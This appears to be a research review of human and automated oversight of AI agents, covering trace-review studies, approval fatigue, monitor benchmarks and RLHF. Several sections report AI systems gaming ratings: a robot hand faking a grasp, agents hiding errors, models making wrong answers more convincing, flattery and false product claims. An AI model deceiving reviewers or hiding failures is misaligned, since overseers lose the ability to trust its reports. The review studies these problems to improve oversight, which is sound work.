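Participants complained that the full log was long and repetitive, so in the second study Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A citation summary gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met them, and what the agent had assumed.

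Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct. In some cases the researchers also accepted the reply that there was not enough information to tell.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged properly | All answers judged properly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 20 of 35 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 22 of 35 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 27 of 35 | 8.7 minutes |

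The specification looks best, but participants also spent longest on it. Each design came with different questions, so the specification may have had easier ones. The study was exploratory, and on wrong answers the best and worst designs differed by only six judgements.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps in the plan seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price off a page. A flowchart of the plan looks much the same whether or not the agent makes such a mistake, so it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

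The third study tested a combined design on 12 new people. The design kept the full log and screenshots and added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the passages and images that supposedly supported it. Requirements had a green tick if the agent had met them, a red cross if the evidence contradicted them and a question mark if the agent could not find out. Each person judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one, and two of the four were wrong in each case.

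| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted as correct | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts, calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, show that the new interface did not help participants catch any more errors. Accuracy rose slightly because participants accepted two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary interface.

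People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new design, and felt more confident about the errors they missed. Both estimates are very uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it.

The green ticks probably explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the lists by hand, as a stand-in for an automatic system, and based them on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick, so the tick was not independent evidence that the trace was correct.

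People also tended to check what was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. A reviewer has to look outside the trace to notice a better source that the agent never visited.

### How developers review agents at work

People in an experiment know that someone is studying how they check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides evidence from ordinary work, based on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. All three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they describe older agents, which the developers mostly gave small tasks.

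The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work and did most of their checking at the end. Several found the checking hard because they had not written the code. They also had to review the code again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

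How closely developers checked the agent's work depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would ask exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations.

Developers relied on four shortcuts to save time. Some judged the work by the agent's plan and paid little attention to what the agent did afterwards. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed summaries, lists of changes or the names of functions for anything odd. Developers also tended to trust the agent when it used a library or programming language they did not know.

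These shortcuts are sensible ways to ration attention, and Dhanorkar and colleagues are right not to call them lazy, but each misses a predictable kind of error. An agent can carry out a good plan badly, and code can pass every test and still fail a requirement that nobody tested, such as the refunds in the billing task. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. That could work where the tests cover everything that matters, but people would still have to think of requirements like refunds in order to test them.

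Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their results agreed. Comparing results can catch a mistake that only one agent makes, but if the prompt is ambiguous, both agents may misread it in the same way.

The interviews show what developers do and why, but not how many errors they miss. They also can't show how common each shortcut is, because the sample was seventeen people, mostly from one well-resourced company.

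### Approving one request after another

Many agents ask permission before taking actions such as running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stop paying close attention to what they are approving after clicking "approve" many times. Anthropic calls this *approval fatigue*.

*The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a later figure of 97%. Neither figure proves that people were careless, because most requests are probably for harmless, routine commands. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. The rate at which people approve dangerous requests is a much better measure of how well they catch errors.

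Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous commands, according to a summary by Hyrax, a software blog. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which judges whether each action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during a session.

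The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but it would be firm evidence only if the later commands were as easy to recognise as the earlier ones. The low starting rate is arguably more serious. Testers let through about five of every six dangerous commands even before they had time to get tired, so regular breaks would not have solved the problem.

Keeping the person to check what the classifier lets through would also add little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and if people caught 13.6% of those, they would stop only about 16. They would probably stop fewer, because a command that gets past the classifier may also look harmless to a person.

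In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for most individual and team plans, saying that it had matched or beaten manual review on every measure tested. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers' agents work without interruption. The classifier also checks for less than a reviewer of the finished work does. It checks only whether an action is dangerous, so it could correctly approve every step of writing the faulty billing code.

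Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole job, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people use their judgement more when the question is large enough to be worth thinking about. But users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch. Even users who review a plan carefully can't tell from their review whether the agent later followed it.

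### Do agents make people worse at overseeing them?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that human oversight of agents tends to undermine itself. It builds on an idea that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine takes over routine work, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. As the machine improves, the operator becomes less prepared for its rare failures.

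According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents make this worse in several ways. The same person has to pursue a goal, approve the agent's actions and foresee their consequences. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Developers who hand over most of their coding also lose practice in the skill they need to review it, and beginners may never acquire that skill. People can therefore remain formally in charge of decisions they no longer understand.

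The short-term part of this argument has good support. In the Microsoft studies, people struggled with long traces, and in Anthropic's test, people approved dangerous commands. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Fan and colleagues as evidence that repeatedly checking AI-written code adds to mental load and fatigue.

The claim that people lose their skills over time is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other kinds of automation, users' accounts, and work such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The experiments with agents described above each lasted a single session. In the longest series of tasks, participants improved after seeing their results, but that is little evidence of what months of delegation would do.

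One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. Despite this difference, people could adapt by giving agents fewer permissions, as some of the interviewed developers did.

Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can increase trust without increasing understanding. The third Microsoft study, which supports their argument, found that an interface with clearer explanations made people more confident, but they accepted just as many wrong answers.

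A third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can build agents that reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown they can build such agents, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes. The first point is enough to answer the objection for anyone deciding whether to trust an agent's work today.

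### Designs that might help

The simplest proposal is for agents to list the requirements they worked to and the assumptions they made. This would address the aquarium error, since someone who reads "assumes the family does not live in Washington" can immediately say whether that is true. Participants in the Microsoft studies praised the lists, and some used them to find errors. But the third study, which tested the lists together with several other features, found that participants caught no more errors. A list also leaves out any assumption that the agent did not identify as one.

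Reviewers might catch more errors if they wrote down the requirements before seeing the agent's answer. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers record their own view first. For the billing task, a reviewer could write one test for each rule in the brief, including one for refunds, before opening the code. This resembles a nurse's independent check of a dose. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants found a defect in much this way. The participant noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the code ignored capital letters, although the brief required it, and wrote a test that failed. Nobody in these studies compared reviewers who wrote tests first with reviewers who did not.

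Linking each claim to the records saves the reviewer from searching for the evidence. This worked well for FaithDetector, the automated reviewer described earlier, which checks a report one claim at a time. For people, the evidence so far is that links save some time. They help most if they lead to the outcome, such as the shopping cart, and least if they lead to another sentence written by the agent. An interface should also distinguish a requirement that separate software has tested from one that the agent says it has met. The Microsoft design would have given both the same green tick.

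A more ambitious approach has another AI system read the whole trace and pick out the few decisions a person should see. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests such monitors in three parts of 100 examples each.

- In the first part, the researchers removed some rules from a task's instructions, and the monitor had to identify what the code did that the instructions no longer specified.
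- In the second, they planted five changes in each program that made it depart from its documentation while still passing its existing tests. These are silent defects.
- The third uses real sessions in which a developer later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only the record up to that point and had to name the decision that most needed the user's attention, with one or two pieces of evidence.

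Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the original material and then with a method that organises it. For an agent session, the method groups each user request with the agent's actions and reply, and keeps links to the original records. The monitor reads these groups instead of one long log.

In the third part, the best models working from the original record cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of sessions. With the organised record, the best score was 61%. The organised record raised this score for all eight models, by 3 to 12 percentage points. It did not help on every measure, and one model became slightly worse at describing the decision.

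Long sessions were harder. Working from the original record, three of the models cited correct evidence in an average of 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% in the longest third. With the organised record, the average for the longest third rose to 53%. A reviewer most needs help with long sessions, because she can't read everything herself.

Even with the best result, a reviewer who looked only at the evidence the monitor cited would have seen none of the right passages in about four sessions out of ten. The test let the monitor name only one decision per session, so a monitor that could name several might do better. But every session in this part contained a decision worth raising, so the scores don't reflect false alarms, which would use up the reviewer's attention. In all of these sessions, a user eventually noticed the problem. Errors that no user noticed may be harder to find,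 although the second part of the benchmark covers some of those.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks based on known problems. In all five, Codex disclosed the key problem only with the added review. In one task, for example, checks of a connection to an outside service had passed because the software reused stored replies and never contacted the service. Five chosen cases can show that the method is usable but not how often it works. AgentMonBench also measures what monitors find, and no one has yet used it to test whether people who receive the monitors' warnings make better decisions.

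### Reviewing less, but better

These results are reasonable grounds for *selective review*, in which people check fewer things and spend longer on each. People who must approve every command waste attention on harmless requests, and in Anthropic's test they stopped few of the dangerous ones. ISMP similarly advises hospitals to use double checks selectively. Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting in advance what an agent may do without permission, checking routine properties automatically, and presenting related changes together so that the reviewer can judge them as a whole.

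Restricting the agent also reduces how much people have to review. Anthropic describes running the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps it from reaching other systems. The sandbox protects those systems even when nobody is paying attention, but users have to set it up again for each new capability, and it doesn't show whether the agent's work is correct.

The main risk of selective review is that the monitor fails to flag a decision that needs review. The reviewer then never sees that decision, and she may assume that all is well because it wasn't flagged. Checking a random sample of the unflagged work would give her some chance of finding out what the monitor misses. Whoever checks that sample would have to be much more thorough than the participants in these experiments were with their code, or they would miss the same silent defects.

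Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in agents' work to see whether reviewers catch them, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. They suggest that an employer respond to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead. The planted errors would also have to resemble the silent defects that agents produce. If they all looked like the billing error, which three quarters of participants fixed, an organisation would overestimate how well its reviewers handle errors like the one in the timetable.

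## Training AI on ratings from people who see only part of the result

When developers train an AI on people's ratings, a reviewer who mistakes a failure for a success makes the AI more likely to fail in the same way again. Over many rounds, the AI's behaviour shifts towards failures that reviewers can't see. This makes the developers' problem harder than an inspector's, because overlooking one closed valve doesn't make other valves more likely to be closed.

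### How the training works

The method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Suppose developers want a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. They show a person two short video clips of the robot and ask which is closer to a backflip.

A program called a *reward model* then learns to predict these choices. It gives every clip a score, and a common formula turns the scores into a prediction:

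probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%. It is 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if A leads by three. When the predictions are wrong, the developers' software adjusts the scores to fit people's choices better.

The robot then tries many movements, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring movements more likely. People compare new clips, and the cycle repeats. Because the reward model does most of the scoring, people need to judge only a small share of the movements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that learned to backflip from about 900 human judgements. The judgements took less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours.

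Developers train chatbots in much the same way, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. In both cases, the reward model learns which outputs people preferred based on the evidence they saw. If that evidence misled them, the model learns to give high scores to whatever misled them.

### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI ran into this problem in the same project, a collaboration with DeepMind. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object and judged its attempts. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the story, points out that people saw the scene from only one angle. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

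Training could make the hand fool people without any plan to do so. Presumably some of the hand's early movements happened to put it in front of the object, raters preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common.

More careful raters might still have been fooled. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the same method, and its instructions for judging simulated robots included "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." A rater could follow that rule and still mistakenly believe she had seen a robot grasp an object.

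The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. This worked well against a trick they had already noticed, but it would not have helped them notice a different one. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the hand fooled people, so the case shows only that this can happen.

### Looking better than it is

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues developed a theory of what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened. They distinguish the full state, everything that happened, from the observation, the part the rater sees. The rater's belief is the probability she gives to each course of events that could have produced what she saw. She rates the AI's work by its average value across those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. ChatGPT users are in this position when they rate an answer without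 seeing the web pages it came from.

In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages. If it does and the installation fails, the log contains nothing about the installation, and the rater can't tell whether the agent failed or never tried. If she thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, she will prefer this log to one that shows an error, and training will teach the agent to hide its errors.

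A simpler version with invented figures shows how much an agent can gain this way. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time, its successes appear in the log, and it hides its failures. When the log is silent, raters assume success with a probability of 70%. If p is the true success rate and b is the probability that raters assume success when they see nothing, then:

apparent success rate = p + (1 − p)b = 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.88

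The agent appears to succeed 88% of the time. Another agent that succeeded 80% of the time and reported every failure would get lower ratings, so training would favour the worse agent.

Hiding failures also weakens the incentive to improve. If the agent that hides its failures raises its true success rate from 60% to 70%, its apparent rate rises only from 88% to 91%, because raters were already counting most of its failures as successes. If an agent that reported its failures made the same improvement, its apparent rate would rise by the full 10 points.

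A rater who knew that this agent logged all its successes would take silence to mean failure. Then b would be zero, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would give correct ratings on average, but they call this unrealistic. The agent's behaviour also changes during training, so a belief about it that was reasonable at the start can become badly wrong.

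### Paying to look good

Raters can also be too suspicious when they see no message. In another example from Lang and colleagues, an installation shows no message if it works and an error if it fails. The agent can ask for a long log that proves the installation worked, but the rater dislikes reading it.

Suppose she values a working installation at 1 and a failed or skipped one at 0, and subtracts 0.2 for the effort of reading the long log. The installation works 90% of the time. The table shows the average rating the agent would get from a suspicious rater, who thinks a silent log means success half the time, and from a trusting rater, who thinks it means success 90% of the time.

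| What the agent does | True value | Suspicious rater | Trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the normal log | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Installs with the long log | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

An agent trained on the suspicious rater's feedback learns to produce long logs, although she would be better off without them, while one trained on the trusting rater's feedback learns to skip the installation. The normal log is the best choice, but however much the rater trusts silence, it never gets the highest rating, because it sometimes shows an error and skipping never does. Telling raters to be more trusting or more sceptical would replace one bad result with the other. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their version of this example, the agents also switched from long logs to skipping as the rater became more trusting.

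Lang and colleagues call the two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. In deceptive inflation, the agent gets better ratings while raters overestimate its work more than they would the best agent's. In overjustification, raters underestimate the agent's work less than they would the best agent's, but the work is less valuable because the agent spends effort on making a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends her weekly meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

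They prove that if this training picks an agent that isn't truly the best, and wouldn't also have accepted the best one, at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is simple accounting:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If an agent looks better to raters than the best agent but is actually worse, they must be overestimating it more, or underestimating it less, than they do the best agent. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a log that depends only on what happened, and training that treats the ratings as if raters had seen everything. It doesn't show how much worse the agent will be.

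### Working backwards from what raters believe

If developers know what raters believe, they can sometimes account for those beliefs when interpreting the ratings. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply this idea to the robot hand. If a rater praised a clip because she believed the hand had grasped the object, developers should treat her praise as approval of grasping, not of moving in front of the camera.

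The installation example shows how this can work. Suppose developers know that the suspicious rater thinks a silent log means success half the time and a skipped installation the other half. She gives these ratings:

| What she sees | Her rating |
|---|---|
| Long log showing success | 0.8 |
| Long log showing failure | −0.2 |
| Normal log with an error | 0 |
| Silent log | 0.5 |

She rates a failure 0.2 lower with a long log than with a normal one, so a long log is worth −0.2 to her. With a long log, she rates a success 1 point higher than a failure, so a success is worth 1. She rates a silent log 0.5, which is the average of the values of a success and a skipped installation, so a skipped installation must be worth 0. The developers now know what she values and can train the agent to install the software with the normal log.

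This doesn't work if two different actions always look the same. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. A goal that gave a huge reward for suppressing messages, and a correspondingly low one for not suppressing them, would fit all her ratings perfectly, and more ratings of the same logs would not rule it out.

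In four simulated settings, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training adjusted to account for the rater's beliefs. Ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while the adjusted training did in three of the four settings. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because in theory the ratings were still ambiguous.

Lang and Forré give a similar example in which a rater overlooks a security weakness in a piece of code and rates it as if it were safe. If she never recognises a weakness in anything she reviews, her ratings are compatible with a goal that rewards weaknesses. Developers can learn more from adding one piece of code in which she does notice a weakness than from adding many in which she doesn't, because they can then work out that she dislikes weaknesses, even though she still misjudges the first piece.

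All of this requires knowing what raters believe. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes about the goal, but only in cases where the ratings would determine the goal if those beliefs were known exactly. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent people's beliefs, but they have not tested this. Li, Liu and colleagues object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) that developers would have to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which isn't practical for open-ended tasks. This objection is serious because the rater in the installation example had only two explanations for a silent log, while there could be thousands for an agent's report on a week of programming.

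### When training made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for real people to detect. The researchers used two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. The question-answering model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice.

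They trained one version of it on general preferences collected on ChatbotArena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers. They trained the other on people's judgements of similar arguments about passages.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in the official set. They chose two because people in their pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

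People then judged the models' work on 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether the model had been through RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each passage question and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

| | Passages, general preferences | Passages, judgements of similar arguments | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
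| Rise in share of work people approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Incorrect human judgements before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Incorrect human judgements after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong work accepted before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong work accepted after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points with general preferences. After RLHF, evaluators of the other question-answering model were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

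The trained models' mistakes had become less obvious. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and when it invented evidence, people found the evidence more convincing.

After RLHF, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Its incorrect programs could pass all of those tests, whereas incorrect programs from before RLHF typically failed the first one. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The program from before RLHF had passed 58.3% of the official tests.

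The evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on passages in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their work was correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not RLHF's training procedure.

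The three-minute limit gave evaluators little time to check passages thousands of words long, and people with an hour for each question would surely have caught more errors. But developers also collect ratings from people in a hurry, and Wen and colleagues note that users of public comparison websites often spend only about a minute. The study is therefore a reasonable test of training on quick ratings, but weak evidence about careful expert review.

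The programming result has a different weakness, because its training used no human ratings. The stand-in for ratings correlated with evaluators' judgements almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63). It was therefore a sensible substitute, but the result is still better evidence about training on weak tests than about training on ratings. The result also rests on ten students, and the rise in their error rates was only just statistically significant.

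Developers could also collect new ratings as the model changes, as OpenAI did with its robots. That would help if raters learned to recognise the new mistakes, but otherwise the new ratings would reward those mistakes again.

### What newer research adds

Raters who see everything the AI wrote may still not know the right answer, and they may then prefer an answer that agrees with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how the reward model can learn this preference and how training can then amplify it.

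Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. By the formula above, the reward model should score the more agreeable answer about 0.2 points higher. An AI trained only to maximise its score would then choose that answer every time, even though the raters preferred it only slightly more often. Developers usually limit how far training can change a model, which should weaken the effect.

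Commercial models show this kind of behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The withdrawal alone doesn't show that human ratings caused the flattery, but the same paper cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people comparing answers tended to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs.

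The clearest experiments on hidden outcomes still use small models. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. A customer who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to rely on what the assistant told her. When the assistants were trained on ratings given right after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose but the real value of their choices fell sharply. One assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution.

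The ratings in this training came from another language model playing the customer, so the experiment doesn't directly show how human ratings would have shaped the assistant. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) finds that RLHF makes models more indifferent to the truth, but it tested models that Liang and colleagues had already trained, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

This kind of training may help explain why some AI agents falsely report success, as described earlier, but none of these experiments traced a deployed agent's false report back to the ratings used to train it.

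### Rating the outcome later

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to show raters the outcome before they rate the conversation. After the simulated customer chooses a product, another model predicts what happens next, such as the customer learning that the television does not have 8K, and the customer then gives a rating. The prediction does not depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant can't get a better rating by making false promises.

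They then tested two versions of the assistant with 200 people, half of whom used each version. Participants rated the conversation after deciding whether to buy, and again after those who bought had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
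| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers kept the product | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with the two assistants at first, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no reason to avoid the one that was misleading its customers.

This is strong evidence that later ratings can help when the outcome is easy to predict. In the shopping task, the simulator only had to compare the product with the customer's requirement. Predicting whether a program will fail in six months would be much harder, and the rating would be only as good as the prediction. Liang and colleagues accept that longer and more complicated tasks will need a more flexible simulation. Developers could use real outcomes instead where those arrive soon enough.

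### Giving raters more to go on

The depth lines for the robot hand gave raters better evidence, and developers can do something similar for language models. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many quick ratings based on partial evidence with a few slower ones based on a full investigation. Even a few full investigations could reveal that when a log shows no errors, something has usually failed.

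Li and colleagues use AI to examine the full record. A monitor reads everything the agent did and either accuses it of a specific deception or reports none. A separate verifier, which combines a language model with fixed checks, decides whether the record supports the accusation. If it does, the monitor gets a reward and the agent gets a penalty. The monitor learns alongside the agent because Li and colleagues expect more capable agents to get around a monitor that never changes.

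The penalty has to be larger than the agent's gain from deception. In the earlier example, an agent that hides a failure gets credit of b, the probability that raters assume success. If the monitor catches a share d of hidden failures, hiding stops paying when:

penalty > b ÷ d

If b is 0.7 and the monitor catches 90% of hidden failures, the penalty only has to exceed about 0.8 times the credit for one success. If the monitor catches 10%, the penalty has to exceed seven times that credit, and an honest agent would lose just as much from one false accusation. If the record contains no sign of the failure, d is zero and no penalty is large enough.

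Li and colleagues prove that their method can still lead to honest behaviour when the verifier makes mistakes, provided the mistakes are small enough that correct accusations still score highest and the penalties remain large enough. In tests, they report that it did 26.0% better than the strongest alternative at reducing deception in role-playing, and that success without deception was 15.3% better in search and 39.8% better in shopping. A weaker monitor could also supervise a stronger agent. The agents were again small models, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

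Raters could also ask the AI about what they can't see. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on this approach. They describe an AI that reads weather measurements and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall, but they have no measurement of sunshine.

One AI might report what it believes, while another might report what its evaluators would accept as true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both AIs get perfect scores, but they can still give different answers about the sunshine, where nobody can correct them. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

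The proof rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that a dishonest AI is the likely result. It also leaves open methods that examine the AI's internal workings. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies one of these, in which a lie detector helps decide which answers to reward. Training can teach the AI to lie in ways the detector misses. The study found this more likely when the tasks differed from those used to build the detector, or when the detector had learned from a different model's answers.

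Wen and colleagues had a similar problem with a detector of this type. It was almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on faulty programs that ordinary RLHF had made more convincing.

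## Estimating the errors that every reviewer missed

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 pieces of work and report errors in 50. They may have caught nearly all the pieces with errors, if there were 55, or only a tenth, if there were 500. The count is 50 in both cases, so a manager who can't observe outcomes needs other evidence to estimate how many errors the reviewers missed.

Some software companies compare the number of defects an inspection finds with past averages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) explains that these companies take an unusually high count as a sign of poor work and an unusually low one as a sign of a poor inspection. But an unusually good document also produces a low count, so the comparison is reliable only if the documents' quality stays roughly constant. If a company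 sets a minimum count, inspectors may also stop looking once they reach it.

A manager can learn more by comparing what separate reviewers found, planting errors she knows about, or having someone inspect a random sample thoroughly.

### Comparing what two reviewers found

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and then catching another batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about half of the population. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works for errors if we treat the errors one reviewer finds as the marked animals and the errors another reviewer finds as the second batch.

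Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The first reviewer found 12 of her colleague's 15, or 80%. If she also found 80% of all the errors, her 20 imply a total of 25:

estimated total = (first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count) ÷ number both found = 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

Together they found 23 different errors, so about two remain.

For this to work, the reviewers have to examine the same version separately, and somebody has to recognise when two differently worded reports describe the same error. The estimate will be too low if the reviewers confer, because they will report more of the same errors, and too high if they specialise in different kinds of error, because they will report fewer of the same ones. The formula also assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, which is rarely true.

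The table applies the formula to 100 errors. In the last column, 90 are easy and 10 are hard, with the same miss rates (2% and 82%) as in the difficulty model described earlier.

| | All equally hard to find | 90 easy, 10 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer finds | 90 | 90 |
| Both find | 81 | about 87 |
| At least one finds | 99 | about 93 |
| Estimated number remaining | 1 | about 0.1 |
| True number remaining | 1 | about 7 |

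The reviewers agree so often because they both find the easy errors, but the formula gives a low estimate of missed errors whenever agreement is high. If a misleading lamp hides the same 10 errors from both reviewers and they both find all the others, the formula gives an estimate of zero missed errors. When outcomes are hidden, high overlap is therefore weak evidence that few errors remain, though low overlap is a more useful warning that many do, provided the reviewers weren't looking for different things.

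Statisticians have developed formulas that allow for differences in how hard errors are to find. The simplest version of one of them, the *jackknife*, estimates the number of missed errors as half the number that only one of the two reviewers found. In the example with hard errors, that gives about three, which is much better than 0.1 but still less than half the true number. No formula can help if the reviewers find exactly the same errors.

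Briand and colleagues tested six such estimators on inspections by software professionals at a NASA centre. The inspectors had read eight documents that set out what a piece of software should do, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Most of these defects had arisen naturally during development and been put back in by researchers. Briand and colleagues combined the inspectors into every possible team of two to six and compared each estimate with the true number of defects.

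The estimates were generally too low, and no estimator was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. The jackknife was typically 27% too low for teams of three, and some of the other estimators occasionally produced estimates that were far too high. For 27 of the 139 possible pairs, several estimators produced no estimate, presumably because the two inspectors had found no defects in common and the formula would have divided by zero. Briand and colleagues recommended using the jackknife with at least four inspectors.

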